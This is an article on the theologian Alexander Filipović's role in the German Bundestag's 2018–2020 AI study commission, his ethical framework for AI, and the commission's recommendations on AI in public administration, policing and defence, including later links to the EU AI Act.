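# Alexander Filipović on the German Bundestag's Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

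## The commission and Filipović's seat on it

Alexander Filipović (born 1975) is a German Catholic theologian and social ethicist who works mainly on the ethics of media and technology. From September 2018 to October 2020 he was one of 19 outside experts on the artificial intelligence study commission of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. The other 19 members were members of parliament. The commission's official title was "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential", and its final report was about 800 pages long.

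A study commission (Enquete-Kommission) brings together members of parliament and outside experts to study a subject and recommend action, but makes no decisions itself. The instrument dates from 1969. Under the rules of procedure reprinted in the Bundestag's *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2014), a chapter of a parliamentary handbook, the Bundestag may set up such a commission to prepare decisions on large and important matters, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. The motion must state the commission's task. The parties' groups in parliament (Fraktionen) agree on the members, and the president of the Bundestag then appoints them.

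In 2018, the federal government had its own advisers on the same questions. Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and spokesperson for the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, explained how the bodies differed in a panel discussion the day after the commission's first meeting, published as Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich (2019), *Künstliche Intelligenz*. The Digital Council, attached to the chancellor, and the Data Ethics Commission belonged to the government. The study commission advised only parliament, and every party group, including those in opposition, had seats on it. Kurz also mentioned a national ethics council that dealt partly with AI, and wondered why so many bodies were working on one subject.

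The commissions exchanged results. The agenda for the study commission's meeting of 4 November 2019, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 14. Sitzung* (2019), opened with a talk by Christiane Woopen and Christiane Wendehorst, the two co-speakers of the Data Ethics Commission. Two members of parliament were then to present the results of a commission on competition law, because they sat on both that commission and the study commission.

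### The task

The governing coalition of the Christian Democratic CDU/CSU and the Social Democratic SPD planned the commission. A leadership resolution of 7 and 8 May 2018, published as the CSU-Landesgruppe's *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018), contained eleven sets of questions for it. Most concern the economy, research, work and data protection, but two directly concern ethics. The coalition asked which ethical principles should apply to developing, using and interacting with AI, and whether there are areas of life where its use is ethically indefensible or ethically required. It also asked what should happen when a machine decides faster than a human, or supposedly more rationally, and which system of values such decisions would rest on.

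The coalition had economic hopes for the commission as well. One of the ethical questions was how ethics could lead to more value creation, and the resolution called for a "balanced" debate, though one that would put the opportunities in the foreground. It also declared the aim of making Germany a leader in AI innovation. The title proposed in May mentioned only "economic potential", but by 28 June 2018, when the Bundestag set the commission up, it also included the words "social and ecological". In the statement *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen*, Bartol (2018), a deputy leader of the SPD group, named CDU/CSU, SPD, the liberal FDP and the left-wing Die Linke as the four party groups behind the joint decision. The Greens and the right-wing AfD also took seats.

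The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, present, according to *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*, Röspel's (2018) report for the SPD members. Its recommendations were due after the summer recess of 2020, early enough for parliament to act on some of them before the next election.

The commission later limited its subject to "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use or realistically expected within a few years, and mostly to systems that learn from data. Lothar Schröder, a trade unionist and expert member, and the SPD member of parliament René Röspel included the passage setting this limit in their volume of extracts from the final report, Schröder and Röspel (2020). The commission thought it very unlikely in 2020 that AI would approach human abilities in the short or medium term, and it based its recommendations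 on the state and the media on that expectation.

### Filipović's career and nomination

Filipović studied Catholic theology, communication science and German. According to his University of Vienna CV, *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Alexander Filipović*, he received his doctorate in Bamberg in 2006 with a dissertation on media ethics. He completed his habilitation, the second thesis that qualifies a German academic for a professorship, in Münster in 2012. It examined the foundations of Christian social ethics, the branch of theology concerned with what makes institutions and social structures just, in relation to philosophical pragmatism, which starts from human practice and experience.

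In 2013 he became professor of media ethics at the Jesuit-run Munich School of Philosophy and held that post throughout the commission's work. The school described the chair as the first in media ethics in Germany. From 2016 he also led a centre for the ethics of media and digital society that the Catholic universities in Bavaria maintain. In 2021 he moved to Vienna as professor of social ethics in the Faculty of Catholic Theology.

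Alongside these posts, he advised the German Bishops' Conference from 2011 to 2021, in its media commission according to a University of Vienna profile. He also belongs to the Central Committee of German Catholics, the main body representing lay Catholics. He was therefore advising the bishops while he served on parliament's study commission, but his seat there came from a party group, not the church.

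The CDU/CSU parliamentary group nominated Filipović to the commission. The Hochschule für Philosophie München announced the nomination on 14 September 2018 in a press release, *Münchner Medienethiker Filipović wird in Enquete-Kommission „Künstliche Intelligenz“ berufen*. The school's president, Johannes Wallacher, was pleased that Filipović's research could now feed directly into political work in Berlin. Filipović said that values including freedom and the common good should guide a future with AI. The press release gives no reason for the CDU/CSU's choice.

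Kurz, who had once sat on an earlier study commission, pointed out on the panel that experts are formally independent even though a party group names each of them. Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist and one of the new commission's experts, was nominated by the FDP, for example, but belonged to no party, felt bound only to personal judgement as a scientist, and admitted to agreeing fairly often with the Greens on matters of substance. The one dispute that had already broken out was over whether every meeting should be public. Burchardt disagreed with the Greens on this, arguing that behind closed doors a researcher could speak without the boss watching on television.

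That is one expert's self-description from the first week, and it cannot show how anybody voted two years later. Not all the experts were independent in Burchardt's sense. Schröder represented the trade unions on the commission and sat on the national board of the union ver.di until September 2019. A party group presumably picks people whose general outlook it finds acceptable, and the commission itself listed the experts by party group. It is fair to conclude that the CDU/CSU wanted Filipović's expertise and counted his seat as one of its own. This does not show that he was a party member or that he agreed with the CDU/CSU on any particular question about AI.

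### The project groups

Because the mandate was broad, the members divided most of the work among six project groups. Each of the six party groups in the Bundestag chaired one. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), the official list of 12 June, names Filipović as a full member of two project groups.

| Project group | Fields | Chair | Filipović |
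|---|---|---|---|
| AI and the Economy | Industry, finance, services, innovation | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | – |
| AI and the State | Administration, security, infrastructure | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) | Full member |
| AI and Health | Care, sport | Anna Christmann (Greens) | – |
| AI and Work, Education, Research | As in the title | René Röspel (SPD) | – |
| AI and Mobility | Energy, logistics, environment | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | – |
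| AI and Media | Social media, opinion-forming, democracy | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Full member |

Both of Filipović's groups thus had a chair from the opposition. Each had 13 full members, eight of them from the coalition's side (five from the CDU/CSU's contingent and three from the SPD's). If all 13 voted, the coalition could have lost any one of its eight votes, including Filipović's, and still had a majority.

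Filipović worked with five of the same colleagues on both bodies, though the two dealt with rather different subjects. Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, like him, was from the CDU/CSU's contingent. The others were Jan Kuhlen and Lena-Sophie Müller for the SPD, Marc Jongen for the AfD and Tabea Rößner for the Greens.

### How a text came about

The commission began its work by hearing invited outside speakers, sometimes in public and sometimes in closed session. At the November 2019 meeting, the Data Ethics Commission was scheduled to give a twenty-minute public talk, followed by questions in closed session. Representatives of the party groups (Obleute, one for each group) met between the full sessions and, according to Burchardt, set the rough direction.

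A project group then wrote a draft report on its field. The draft went to the full commission, where members from outside the group could also propose amendments. The November agenda included a debate on the draft of "AI and the State" and its amendments, followed by decisions on all outstanding amendments to the drafts on the economy, the state and health.

The commission then published summaries from its first three project groups on 19 December 2019. Röspel (2019), in *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein*, described them as provisional. The commission published the summaries on work, mobility and media on 25 September 2020, according to Röspel (2020), in *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI*. The media summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“* (2020), is dated 7 September and headed "summary of the provisional results".

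These summaries give the view of a group or its majority, and may mention dissent only in a footnote. In the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), the summary on the economy, one footnote records that "a minority of the project group" wanted public support only for AI that serves the common good. It does not name the members of this minority or give their number. Although Filipović is a Catholic social ethicist, there is little reason to attribute this view to him, since he does not appear on the list for that group.

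Daniela Kolbe, the SPD member of parliament who chaired the commission, handed its final report to Schäuble on 28 October 2020, as shown in an official photograph by Schacht (2020), in *Übergabe von Berichten*. By then the commission and its project groups had held 94 meetings. The main parts of the report, printed as Bundestag document 19/23700, are an umbrella report on matters common to all fields, such as data, discrimination, law, ethics and the use of AI against pandemics, followed by the reports of the six project groups. Members who disagreed with the majority could add a signed minority statement (Sondervotum). Schröder and Röspel counted 71 of these, and six replies to them.

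### What a single member can answer for

Collective authorship makes it hard to trace an idea to one person, but the party groups had reasons to try. On the day of the handover, Röspel (2020), in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, listed recommendations that the SPD "was able to achieve", among them stronger employee participation in companies. That may be true, but it is a party's account of its own success, and Röspel wrote in the same release that the 38 members had "sometimes also argued".

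Schröder's scorecard is more useful because it also records defeats. The volume of extracts includes a list of 21 trade union demands, which Schröder graded by how far the commission had taken them up. Fifteen got a green mark for agreement and four a yellow one for partial agreement. Two got a red one: state-funded part-time training and the protection of whistleblowers. The grades are Schröder's own and probably generous in places, but they show that even an expert who had worked on the report for two years did not find everything the unions wanted in it.

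What Filipović said at a hearing, wrote under his own name or signed can be treated as his position. A summary or report by one of his project groups gives the position of that group's majority. He had the chance to influence it, but without further evidence we can't tell which sentences he wrote, supported or merely accepted. The umbrella report and the adopted recommendations give the commission's position, and this includes the ethics chapter, even where a passage sounds like him. A minority statement represents only the people who signed it, not the rest of their party group.

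The lack of a signature on a minority statement is weak evidence at best that a member agreed with the majority. The member may instead have accepted a compromise or thought the point too small for a formal dissent.

We could not check document 19/23700 to see whether Filipović signed any of the 71 minority statements or six replies. We therefore cannot list the subjects and co-signatories of any he signed, and the omission is not evidence of where he agreed or disagreed with the majority.

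## Ethics in the commission: the hearings and Filipović's own statements

The commission put "AI and Ethics" on its agenda three times in the spring of 2019. Each time, an outside speaker was to explain two ethical concepts in a ten-minute public talk and then take members' questions in closed session.

### The three sessions

According to the Bundestag's (2019) agendas, Joachim Fetzer of the German Business Ethics Network was to open the series on 1 April with a talk on trust and the common good. The agendas list Carla Hustedt of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large private foundation, as the speaker on responsibility and transparency for 6 May, and Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg for the third talk, on justice and non-discrimination, on 3 June. Simon has been professor of ethics in information technology there since 2017. A brochure from the Deutscher Ethikrat (2024), Germany's national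 ethics council, also lists her as a council member and former spokesperson of its working group on humans and machines.

An agenda shows only what the commission planned, but for the last of the three meetings there is also a report from the day itself. In *Enquête Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), the internet industry association eco reported that its board member Norbert Pohlmann had taken part as an expert. Pohlmann was scheduled to speak on data security, immediately after the session on ethics.

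The commission gave ethics only about half an hour per session, including the closed discussion. Across the same three afternoons, it planned 105 minutes of public talks on the economy, the law and data, compared with 30 on ethics. With six large concepts to cover in 30 minutes, the ethics talks cannot have gone much beyond definitions, though the members could discuss the concepts further in their project groups.

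The commission chose three outside speakers for ethics, so Filipović was not one of them. It did sometimes ask its own experts to give talks. Jan Kuhlen was to speak on liability on 6 May and Stefan Heumann on competition for data on 3 June. Filipović would have asked the ethics speakers any questions in closed session.

At the meeting of 6 May, before they had heard Simon on justice, the members also discussed in closed session a possible outline of the umbrella report, which was to contain the chapter on ethics.

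Filipović was not listed as a speaker at the commission's closing public event either. On 28 September 2020, a month before it handed over its final report, the commission presented its work in a live broadcast and took questions from viewers. The programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), had three panels of experts and two rounds in which members of parliament summed up for their party groups. There was no panel on ethics. The panel on society, the state and media covered both of Filipović's fields, but its members were Burchardt, Müller and Müller-Lietzkow, the last two of whom had served with him in both project groups. Only nine of the 19 experts were on any panel, so his absence is weak evidence of his standing in the commission.

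### What Filipović said while the commission was at work

In the Hochschule für Philosophie München's press release announcing his nomination to the commission, Filipović named freedom, the common good, justice and ecological values as standards for a future with AI. He also said that algorithms and self-learning systems need ethical reflection once they influence public communication, and that he expected AI to change society, the economy and culture. The common good and justice were later among the six concepts in the ethics sessions, but freedom and ecology were not, although the commission's title included the word "ecological".

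Filipović gave a fuller statement in early 2020, more than a year into the commission's work, when he attended a conference on AI in the Vatican. Bishop Gebhard Fürst, who chaired the media commission of the German Bishops' Conference, summarised Filipović's views in the foreword to a discussion paper, *Digitalität und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), citing an interview with Vatican News. According to Fürst, Filipović did not think the world needed another code of ethics for AI and thought it would be better to support movements around the world that were already considering how to use AI responsibly.

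Filipović thought the main international problem was that many countries were trying to lead in AI, whether in business, research or the military. He thought the economic momentum behind the technology would make it difficult to regulate effectively. But he said people could still decide how to use AI, for example by creating incentives to develop "good AI" that really helps people.

The CDU/CSU and SPD had set up the commission with the declared aim of making Germany a leader in AI innovation. Filipović, whom the CDU/CSU had nominated, was publicly describing the race for leadership as a problem while the commission was still writing its recommendations. His criticism fits awkwardly with the commission's aim, even though he did not mention Germany in the remarks that Fürst reported and a country can want to lead in "good AI".

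### Participatory justice

Justice was the third of the four standards of 2018. In Filipović's work it mostly means participatory justice (Beteiligungsgerechtigkeit), the idea that a just society lets everyone share in social life and contribute to it. People share in it when they have access to it and benefit from it, and they contribute when they help make it or have a say in what it becomes. On this view, someone who receives a fair share of goods but has no influence on the rules is still treated unjustly.

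Filipović applied the idea to AI in *Ethische Urteilsfindung im Kontext von KI-Systemen*, an expert paper of December 2023 written with Susanna Endres, a specialist in media ethics education. They treat AI systems as a means of taking part in society and conclude that the systems should be available to everybody, which is the sharing half of the idea. They add that participation includes taking part in the political decisions that shape people's technical surroundings.

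The second half applies to companies as well as to the state. Endres and Filipović argue that because digital environments matter so much to people's lives, everyone should have an equal chance to help shape them, and platform operators should give their users the means to do so. Anyone who can shape a shared environment is in turn responsible for doing so justly and humanely. A government that gave every citizen free access to a chatbot would therefore meet only part of the demand, because citizens would also need some say over where the authorities use such systems and under what rules.

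### A procedure for ethical judgement

The same paper contains Filipović's most detailed account of how people should reach a judgement about AI. Endres and Filipović wrote it for Digitales Deutschland, a project on digital skills, with both ordinary users and institutions in mind. It appeared three years after the commission finished, so it is not evidence of how he argued there.

They define an ethical judgement as a reasoned conviction about a practical problem with a moral side. Choosing between coffee and tea is a practical problem but not normally a moral one. People often do the right thing without deliberating, for instance among friends. They need a procedure only when they are unsure how to act, and other people must be able to follow their reasons.

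The procedure has three stages: see, judge, act. It goes back to Joseph Cardijn, the founder of the Young Christian Workers, and became a standard method in Catholic social teaching. Endres and Filipović rely on an earlier account by the theologian Konrad Hilpert for the detail within each stage.

Seeing means getting the facts straight before evaluating anything. This involves first working out what the problem is, including the aims and the means, then identifying the people and organisations involved, their interests and the law that applies to them, and finally finding out what alternatives there are. With AI this stage is harder than it sounds, because people often don't notice that they are using it. Endres and Filipović mention search engines, health insurers' chatbots and the machines that take back empty bottles. They also blame the media's focus on humanoid robots and self-driving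 cars, which draws attention away from plain algorithmic systems that already have large effects on people's lives. The commission had likewise limited its subject to systems in use or within reach.

One of their examples is a navigation app, which is useful to the driver and runs unnoticed in the background. Its location data might also interest the police, advertisers, insurers or medical researchers, and the driver cannot easily tell who profits in the end.

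Judging has four steps:

1. Connect the situation with ethical principles.
2. Bring out the assumptions and ideals about human beings that people have carried into the discussion, and examine them critically.
3. Identify the ethical core of the problem, and weigh principles, values and ideals against each other where they conflict.
4. Check whether each alternative is appropriate, taking its consequences and side effects into account.

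For the first and third steps, Endres and Filipović sort ethical standards into three levels, a distinction Filipović had published earlier in 2023.

| Level | Standards for AI | How far they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | Freedom, dignity | Unconditionally |
| Guiding perspectives | Safety, sustainability, participation | Across many different cases |
| Guiding values | Transparency, fairness, respect, control over one's own data | Depending on the situation, the person and the culture |

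The principles start from the individual and individual rights. Freedom concerns whether a system gives people more or less room to act. Dignity forbids using people merely as a means, discriminating against them or restricting their rights. The perspectives concern people's relation to technology and to each other. Safety, for example, is more than a technical standard, because human beings are vulnerable in different ways and those who develop, sell or use AI have to take care accordingly.

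Acting is a separate stage because people may know the right answer and still not follow it. They also have to accept the judgement as their own, and Endres and Filipović think feelings, above all empathy, matter for this. What happens in practice then affects how people see the next case, so the three stages overlap.

### When the values conflict

The 2018 list gives no guidance for cases where freedom, the common good, justice and ecological values conflict, which is an obvious weakness. In the navigation app example, suppose that a car insurer offers a discount to drivers who hand over their location data. The scheme might be fairer, since careful drivers would stop paying for reckless ones, and safer, if people drove more slowly. But drivers would have less control over their own data. A critic could fairly suspect that supporters and opponents will each pick the value that suits them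 and present their choice as ethics.

The three levels resolve part of this. Because dignity holds unconditionally, no gain in efficiency could justify an insurer secretly collecting the data and using drivers merely as a source of profit. But the levels are not a full ranking. Endres and Filipović write that there are very different methods of relating principles, perspectives and values to one another, and they do not choose one. If the discount scheme is open and voluntary, neither dignity nor freedom obviously forbids it, and the conflict between fairness, safety and data protection remains.

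They also reply that the critic expects too much. Following Aristotle, they hold that ethics cannot be as exact as mathematics and that it is a mistake to look for a single clear solution to every moral problem. A judgement is still not a matter of mood, because people have to recognise the conflict, give reasons that others can understand and look at the likely consequences, preferably in discussion. On this view, the list sets out what people must consider and was never meant to produce answers by itself.

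This is a sensible account of how to think about a hard case, but it is less useful to a legislator, because two people can follow every step in good faith and still disagree about the insurer. The commission decided by majority and let dissenting members record their views in minority statements, and the procedure offers no better way to settle a disagreement.

Filipović can add participatory justice. If reasoning alone will not settle a conflict, it matters a great deal who takes part in settling it, and he thinks the people affected should. In the example, that would mean drivers as well as insurers and ministries. But participation is itself one of the standards on the list, so someone who ranks safety higher, and would rather leave the decision to specialists, has no reason yet to let it decide the conflict. Filipović could reply that people who must live under a rule are entitled to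 a say in it whatever their other values are. This seems to be his strongest answer, but it is an argument for democracy in general and does not favour any particular rule for AI.

### From ethics to regulation

Filipović's standards have changed somewhat since 2018. In the 2023 paper, freedom is still at the top, with dignity now beside it. Ecological values return as sustainability, and justice appears mainly through participation. The common good has no place of its own in the three levels, but he has not given it up. In *Digitale Verantwortung von Medienunternehmen*, Filipović and Altmeppen present it as one of the foundations of corporate digital responsibility, the idea that companies have special duties in a digital society. The common good is also central to his 2025 writing on AI.

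Filipović has come to put more emphasis on law. In his 2020 remarks, he treated regulation as difficult and put his hopes in incentives and movements. In the 2023 paper, Endres and Filipović argue that it is unfair to ask individuals to become competent users of AI unless lawmakers also do their duty to create safe conditions. They add that some systems should perhaps not be on the market at all, because using them responsibly would demand too much of people. In their view, lawmakers in the United States are holding back, and where that happens the public has to insist on corporate responsibility, possibly through self-regulation under state supervision.

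These positions are compatible, since a person can think regulation is both hard and necessary. The remarks of 2020 survive only in a bishop's short summary. The public debate had also changed by the end of 2023, when ChatGPT had brought generative AI into everyday life.

The same concern with politics runs through his response to *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's doctrinal note of January 2025 on artificial and human intelligence. In an English commentary with the same title, published that May, Filipović welcomed much of the note. He liked its picture of human beings as bodily creatures who live in relationships, and he shared the Vatican's worry about the power of a few large companies. He had two main criticisms.

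One difference is philosophical. The Vatican contrasts human beings with machines, whereas Filipović thinks people have never had access to reality without some kind of tool. If relationships make people what they are, their relationships with machines also change how they see themselves and the world. Societies therefore have to ask which of these relationships they want and how to design them.

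Filipović's other criticism is political. The note calls for ways of governing AI, but he objects that it does not discuss global regulation, even in its section on war. In the English text, he says it lacks any account of the "transition from ethics to design". "Design" could suggest product development, but the German version, which the Austrian church website katholisch.at quoted in *Wiener Sozialethiker* (2025), has "Gestaltung", or shaping. Endres and Filipović had used the same word in 2023 for politics and governance in the widest sense. His complaint is therefore that the Vatican names the right values but does not explain how they could become rules and institutions.

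He asks the missing question himself, which is how we can democratise AI and make it a public good. He argues that only then can it serve the common good worldwide. This ties the common good of 2018 more closely to participatory justice than before, since AI would now have to be under democratic control to benefit everyone. But he does not say which laws or institutions would achieve this. For example, a public body could own the models, or a regulator could force companies to open them up, and these are very different policies. His objection to the Vatican applies to his own commentary too, though a short review can't be expected to set out a legislative programme.

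His 2026 book, *Pragmatismus, Gerechtigkeit, Technikethik*, places AI within a wider theory of Christian social ethics. The University of Vienna's publication list shows three chapters on participatory justice, including one on how sharing and contributing are related. A later chapter on the human person and technology discusses the Catholic thinker Romano Guardini, and a 21-page chapter covers the ethical and social consequences of AI. In the same year, Filipović published an article on education and media in the theological journal *Communio*, with a subtitle that includes the phrase "with and against" to describe participation and AI technologies.

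## AI in public administration, policing and defence

Filipović belonged to the project group "AI and the State", whose remit ranged from benefit offices to weapons. The group's provisional results appeared in a summary dated 18 December 2019, and members of parliament soon asked the government about them. The Ministry of Education and Research replied on 9 April 2020 (Bundestag 2020). Schröder and Röspel reprinted long passages from the group's chapter in the final report.

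The group thought that the state, because it exercises public authority, had to take special care with AI systems that affect people's chances of taking part in society. People who distrust a benefit office's software can't switch to another office, as they could with a bank.

These are the group's collective findings. Some of them fit Filipović's published work well, especially the recommendation to involve citizens' groups, welfare associations and disability associations early, while an authority is still choosing its criteria and data. This recommendation is close to his idea of participatory justice, but the similarity doesn't show that he proposed it.

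### Risk classes and transparency

The group wanted authorities to assign a risk class, without exception, to every system they use that is built on a statistical model learned from data. The class would depend on how much harm a wrong result could do, and would determine how much the authority must disclose and how well other people must be able to trace the results.

The government's Data Ethics Commission had proposed such a scale in October 2019. The scale had five levels, from systems that need no special rules to systems so harmful that the state should ban them wholly or in part.

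The important threshold in the project group's scheme was a "non-trivial" potential for harm. Schröder and Röspel document that, above this threshold, an authority would have to disclose the data behind the system, the type and quality of the input, and the criteria for judging the system's quality. Staff who make decisions with such a system would need training in how machine learning works, and especially in the statistical nature of its results, since a score of 80 per cent describes a pattern in past cases and does not prove anything about the person being assessed.

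In the umbrella report, the commission was more cautious about regulation. It warned against putting AI systems under general suspicion and wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications. The two positions are compatible if an authority classifies every learned system but has to meet demanding requirements only for the risky ones. They still differ in emphasis, and much depends on where "non-trivial" harm begins.

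The group also hoped that AI would make applications simpler, offer services in several languages at any hour and leave officials more time to advise people in person. It proposed a fund for AI applications that serve the common good.

### Why learning systems may not exercise discretion

German administrative law distinguishes bound decisions from discretionary ones. In a bound decision, the law prescribes the result, usually with words such as "must", once certain conditions are met. In a discretionary decision, the authority may choose between several lawful results and has to weigh the circumstances.

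The commission concluded that an authority may fully automate a decision only if the law dictates the outcome and a statute expressly allows automation. It based this on the constitutional right to challenge the state's actions in court. A court can review how an official used discretion only if it knows the main considerations behind the decision. Older expert systems, which follow rules written by people, can reveal those considerations, but neural networks and other learning systems could not in 2020, so the commission ruled them out for discretionary decisions. It applied the same reasoning where an authority has leeway in judging whether a vague legal condition is met.

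This objection would disappear if a learning system could one day show its real reasons. Anyone who thinks that only a human should decide whether to show leniency would need a different argument, such as the umbrella report's statement that only humans can bear responsibility.

In its chapter, the project group went further and saw no way at present to use learning systems where an authority must explain and justify its decision. Taken literally, that would exclude them from most official decisions, since German authorities normally have to give reasons in writing. But the group also expected AI to issue some decisions independently and make recommendations in others, depending on how much leeway the rules leave. Most plausibly, it objected to learning systems making the decision, not to every use of them in preparing one.

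Machine recommendations are the harder case because the law did not regulate them and nobody knew how often officials would contradict them in everyday work. The group wanted research on this question. The commission explained that the more reliably officials follow a recommendation, the more the recommendation itself burdens the citizen, and the more likely the authority is to need a statute permitting it.

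### An example: sorting benefit applications

Suppose that a benefit office wants a model trained on old files to score new applications by how likely they are to contain errors. A clerk would closely check the applications with high scores, and the others would go through quickly. The commission left AI in welfare administration mainly to another project group, "AI and Work, Education, Research", but the rules on risk classes apply to every authority.

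Before buying the model, the office would have to define its purpose, set quality targets, choose a measure of fairness, assess the likely consequences and check the law. A wrong flag could delay someone's rent money by weeks, so the harm is not trivial and the disclosure duties apply. The office would have to disclose, for example, which years' files the model was trained on, whether it uses income or address, how reliable those entries are and how many flagged applications contain errors.

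Next comes the check for discrimination. The following figures are invented.

| | Applicants with German names | Applicants with foreign names |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Applications with errors | 400 | 100 |
| Errors the model finds | 360 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| Correct applications it flags | 440 of 7,600 (5.8%) | 310 of 1,900 (16.3%) |

The model finds errors equally well in both groups, so by that measure it is fair. But an honest applicant with a foreign name is nearly three times as likely to face a close check. This is why the office has to choose its measure of fairness beforehand; otherwise it could pick whichever one makes the model look fair. The group also required that a system not discriminate in actual use, including when people work with it. The office would therefore have to compare the final decisions as well as the scores, because clerks might correct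 the imbalance or make it worse.

In a motion printed by the Bundestag, Die Linke pointed to a real case of this kind of harm in the Netherlands, where the authorities unlawfully reclaimed benefits from people whose names they did not identify as Dutch.

The office then has to decide the applications. An ordinary program can calculate the payment if the law requires the office to pay anyone who meets the conditions and a statute allows automation. If an applicant who was overpaid asks the office to waive repayment, and the law leaves that to the office's discretion, a clerk has to decide, because a high score from a model is not a reason that a court could review.

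Finally, the group proposed that people should be able to object and have a human handle their case. This would do little for the applicant in the example if the second clerk saw the same score and trusted it, rather than starting again from the documents. The proposal's value therefore depends on whether officials really do contradict the machine's output, which the group wanted researchers to study.

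### Whether to allow the highest risk class

The group did not agree on whether the state should use systems in the highest risk class at all.

The case for a ban is that mistakes at this level can be serious or irreversible, and people can't avoid the authority that makes them. Disclosure may explain a mistake but does not undo it. A ban is also easier to enforce than a long list of conditions, which an overworked office may meet only on paper.

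However, a high risk class means only that a system's errors would be serious, not that it makes more of them than officials do. If a model helps a youth welfare office notice children in danger whom its staff would have missed, banning it could lead to deaths. The umbrella report's call for proportionality and for judging each use individually lends some support to this argument.

The rule on discretion partly defuses this dispute, since it already keeps learning systems from deciding many of the gravest cases alone. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether such systems may advise the officials who decide. It would be reasonable to permit this only after tests show that officials do better with the system than without it, and that they still overrule it when it is wrong.

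### Facial recognition and predictive policing

The group applied similar principles to the police. It wanted the state to weigh security against possible restrictions of civil rights, and it demanded that police AI systems not discriminate and that they meet special standards of transparency. Its members disagreed about what these principles meant for facial recognition and predictive policing.

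From August 2017 to July 2018, the Federal Police tested facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, according to the Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018). The police published their final report in October 2018. According to a later Bundestag document, the federal government conceded that no federal law specifically authorised automated video analysis, but considered an existing provision of the Federal Police Act sufficient.

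Even an accurate system produces many false alarms when it scans a crowd. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the police are looking for 20 of them. A system that recognises 80 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others raises about 116 alarms, of which about 100 are false.

Supporters can answer that an officer clears up most false alarms in a minute or two, and that 16 wanted people are worth the trouble. Better software would also reduce the errors, but it would not address the other main objection, that the police would be checking the faces of 100,000 people they don't suspect of anything. Someone who holds this view could consider a perfect system worse than a poor one, because some of those people might stay away from a demonstration if they expected the police to identify them there.

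Predictive policing uses past data to estimate where crimes will happen or who might commit them. The federal government had stated that no federal authority used such systems at the time. The method appeals to police forces with few patrols, which want to send them where burglars are likely to strike next. But police records show where officers found crime, which depends partly on where they looked. If police send more patrols to a district because of a prediction, they will record more offences there, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. This is a smaller problem for burglaries, which victims usually report, than for drug offences, which the police mostly discover through their own checks. Predictions about places are therefore easier to defend than predictions about individuals, at least for some crimes.

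### The EU AI Act

The study commission recommended in its umbrella report that Germany help develop the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI into a uniform European approach to risk, with certification and approval procedures. The EU's AI Act, adopted on 13 June 2024, is also built on levels of risk, but the European plans were public before the study commission finished, and nothing shows that the German project group influenced them.

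Under the Act, some practices are illegal, high-risk systems must meet strict requirements, certain other systems must be recognisable as AI, and most systems face few duties or none. A 2026 Bundestag document lists the requirements for high-risk systems as covering risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency and human oversight. A model that assesses whether people are entitled to public benefits generally counts as high-risk. Those overseeing high-risk systems must also know that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which was the group's worry about recommendations.

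People significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The group proposed a stronger right, to have a human handle the case. European data protection law already includes a right to human intervention, but mainly for fully automated decisions.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is relevant to benefit offices and the police, while the later one concerns AI built into regulated products such as machines. Meanwhile, in a parliamentary question printed by the Bundestag, Die Linke counted more than 200 AI applications in the federal government and contrasted this with the study commission's many recommendations for the public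 sector.

The Act partly bans the two police technologies. It forbids the police to identify people remotely in public spaces in real time, but member states can allow exceptions, for instance to search for missing persons or prevent a terrorist attack. It also forbids using profiling alone to predict that an individual will commit a crime, but still allows predictions about places.

Germany is still debating the leeway this leaves. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) is the committee report of 10 June on the German law implementing the Act. In a motion printed by the Bundestag, Die Linke objected that the cabinet's version of this law did nothing to restrict remote biometric identification. The party also pointed to a 2025 Interior Ministry draft that would give federal authorities extensive powers to use it.

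### Autonomous weapons

The project group's most far-reaching dispute was over lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision in each case. The AI Act does not cover military systems, so this dispute has to be settled elsewhere.

On 6 May 2019 the group heard 20-minute talks on the subject from the computer scientist Hans-Jörg Kreowski and from Rüdiger Bohn of the Foreign Office, representing the government's commissioner for disarmament. About half an hour of discussion followed. Kreowski (2019) described the session in *Ein kurzer Einblick in die Arbeit der Enquête-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, written for the journal of FIfF, an association of computer scientists who campaign for peace.

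Kreowski considered most military plans for AI wishful thinking, because nobody had shown that there were enough suitable examples to train the systems. Autonomous weapons were the exception. The usual objection to them is that humans must not hand over decisions about life and death to machines. He added a technical objection, since he thought it practically impossible to program the rules of the law of war, such as the protection of civilians.

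Kreowski also saw little difference between fully autonomous weapons and armed drones that find targets on their own but leave the decision to fire to a pilot. In his view, the drone's information is so suggestive that the pilot has hardly any choice. This is the same problem as with the benefit clerk who follows the score, but the consequences are far worse. If Kreowski is right, a treaty that merely requires a human to press the button would achieve little. But he inferred this partly from the many civilian deaths in past drone attacks, which could also have had other causes, such as bad intelligence or reckless orders.

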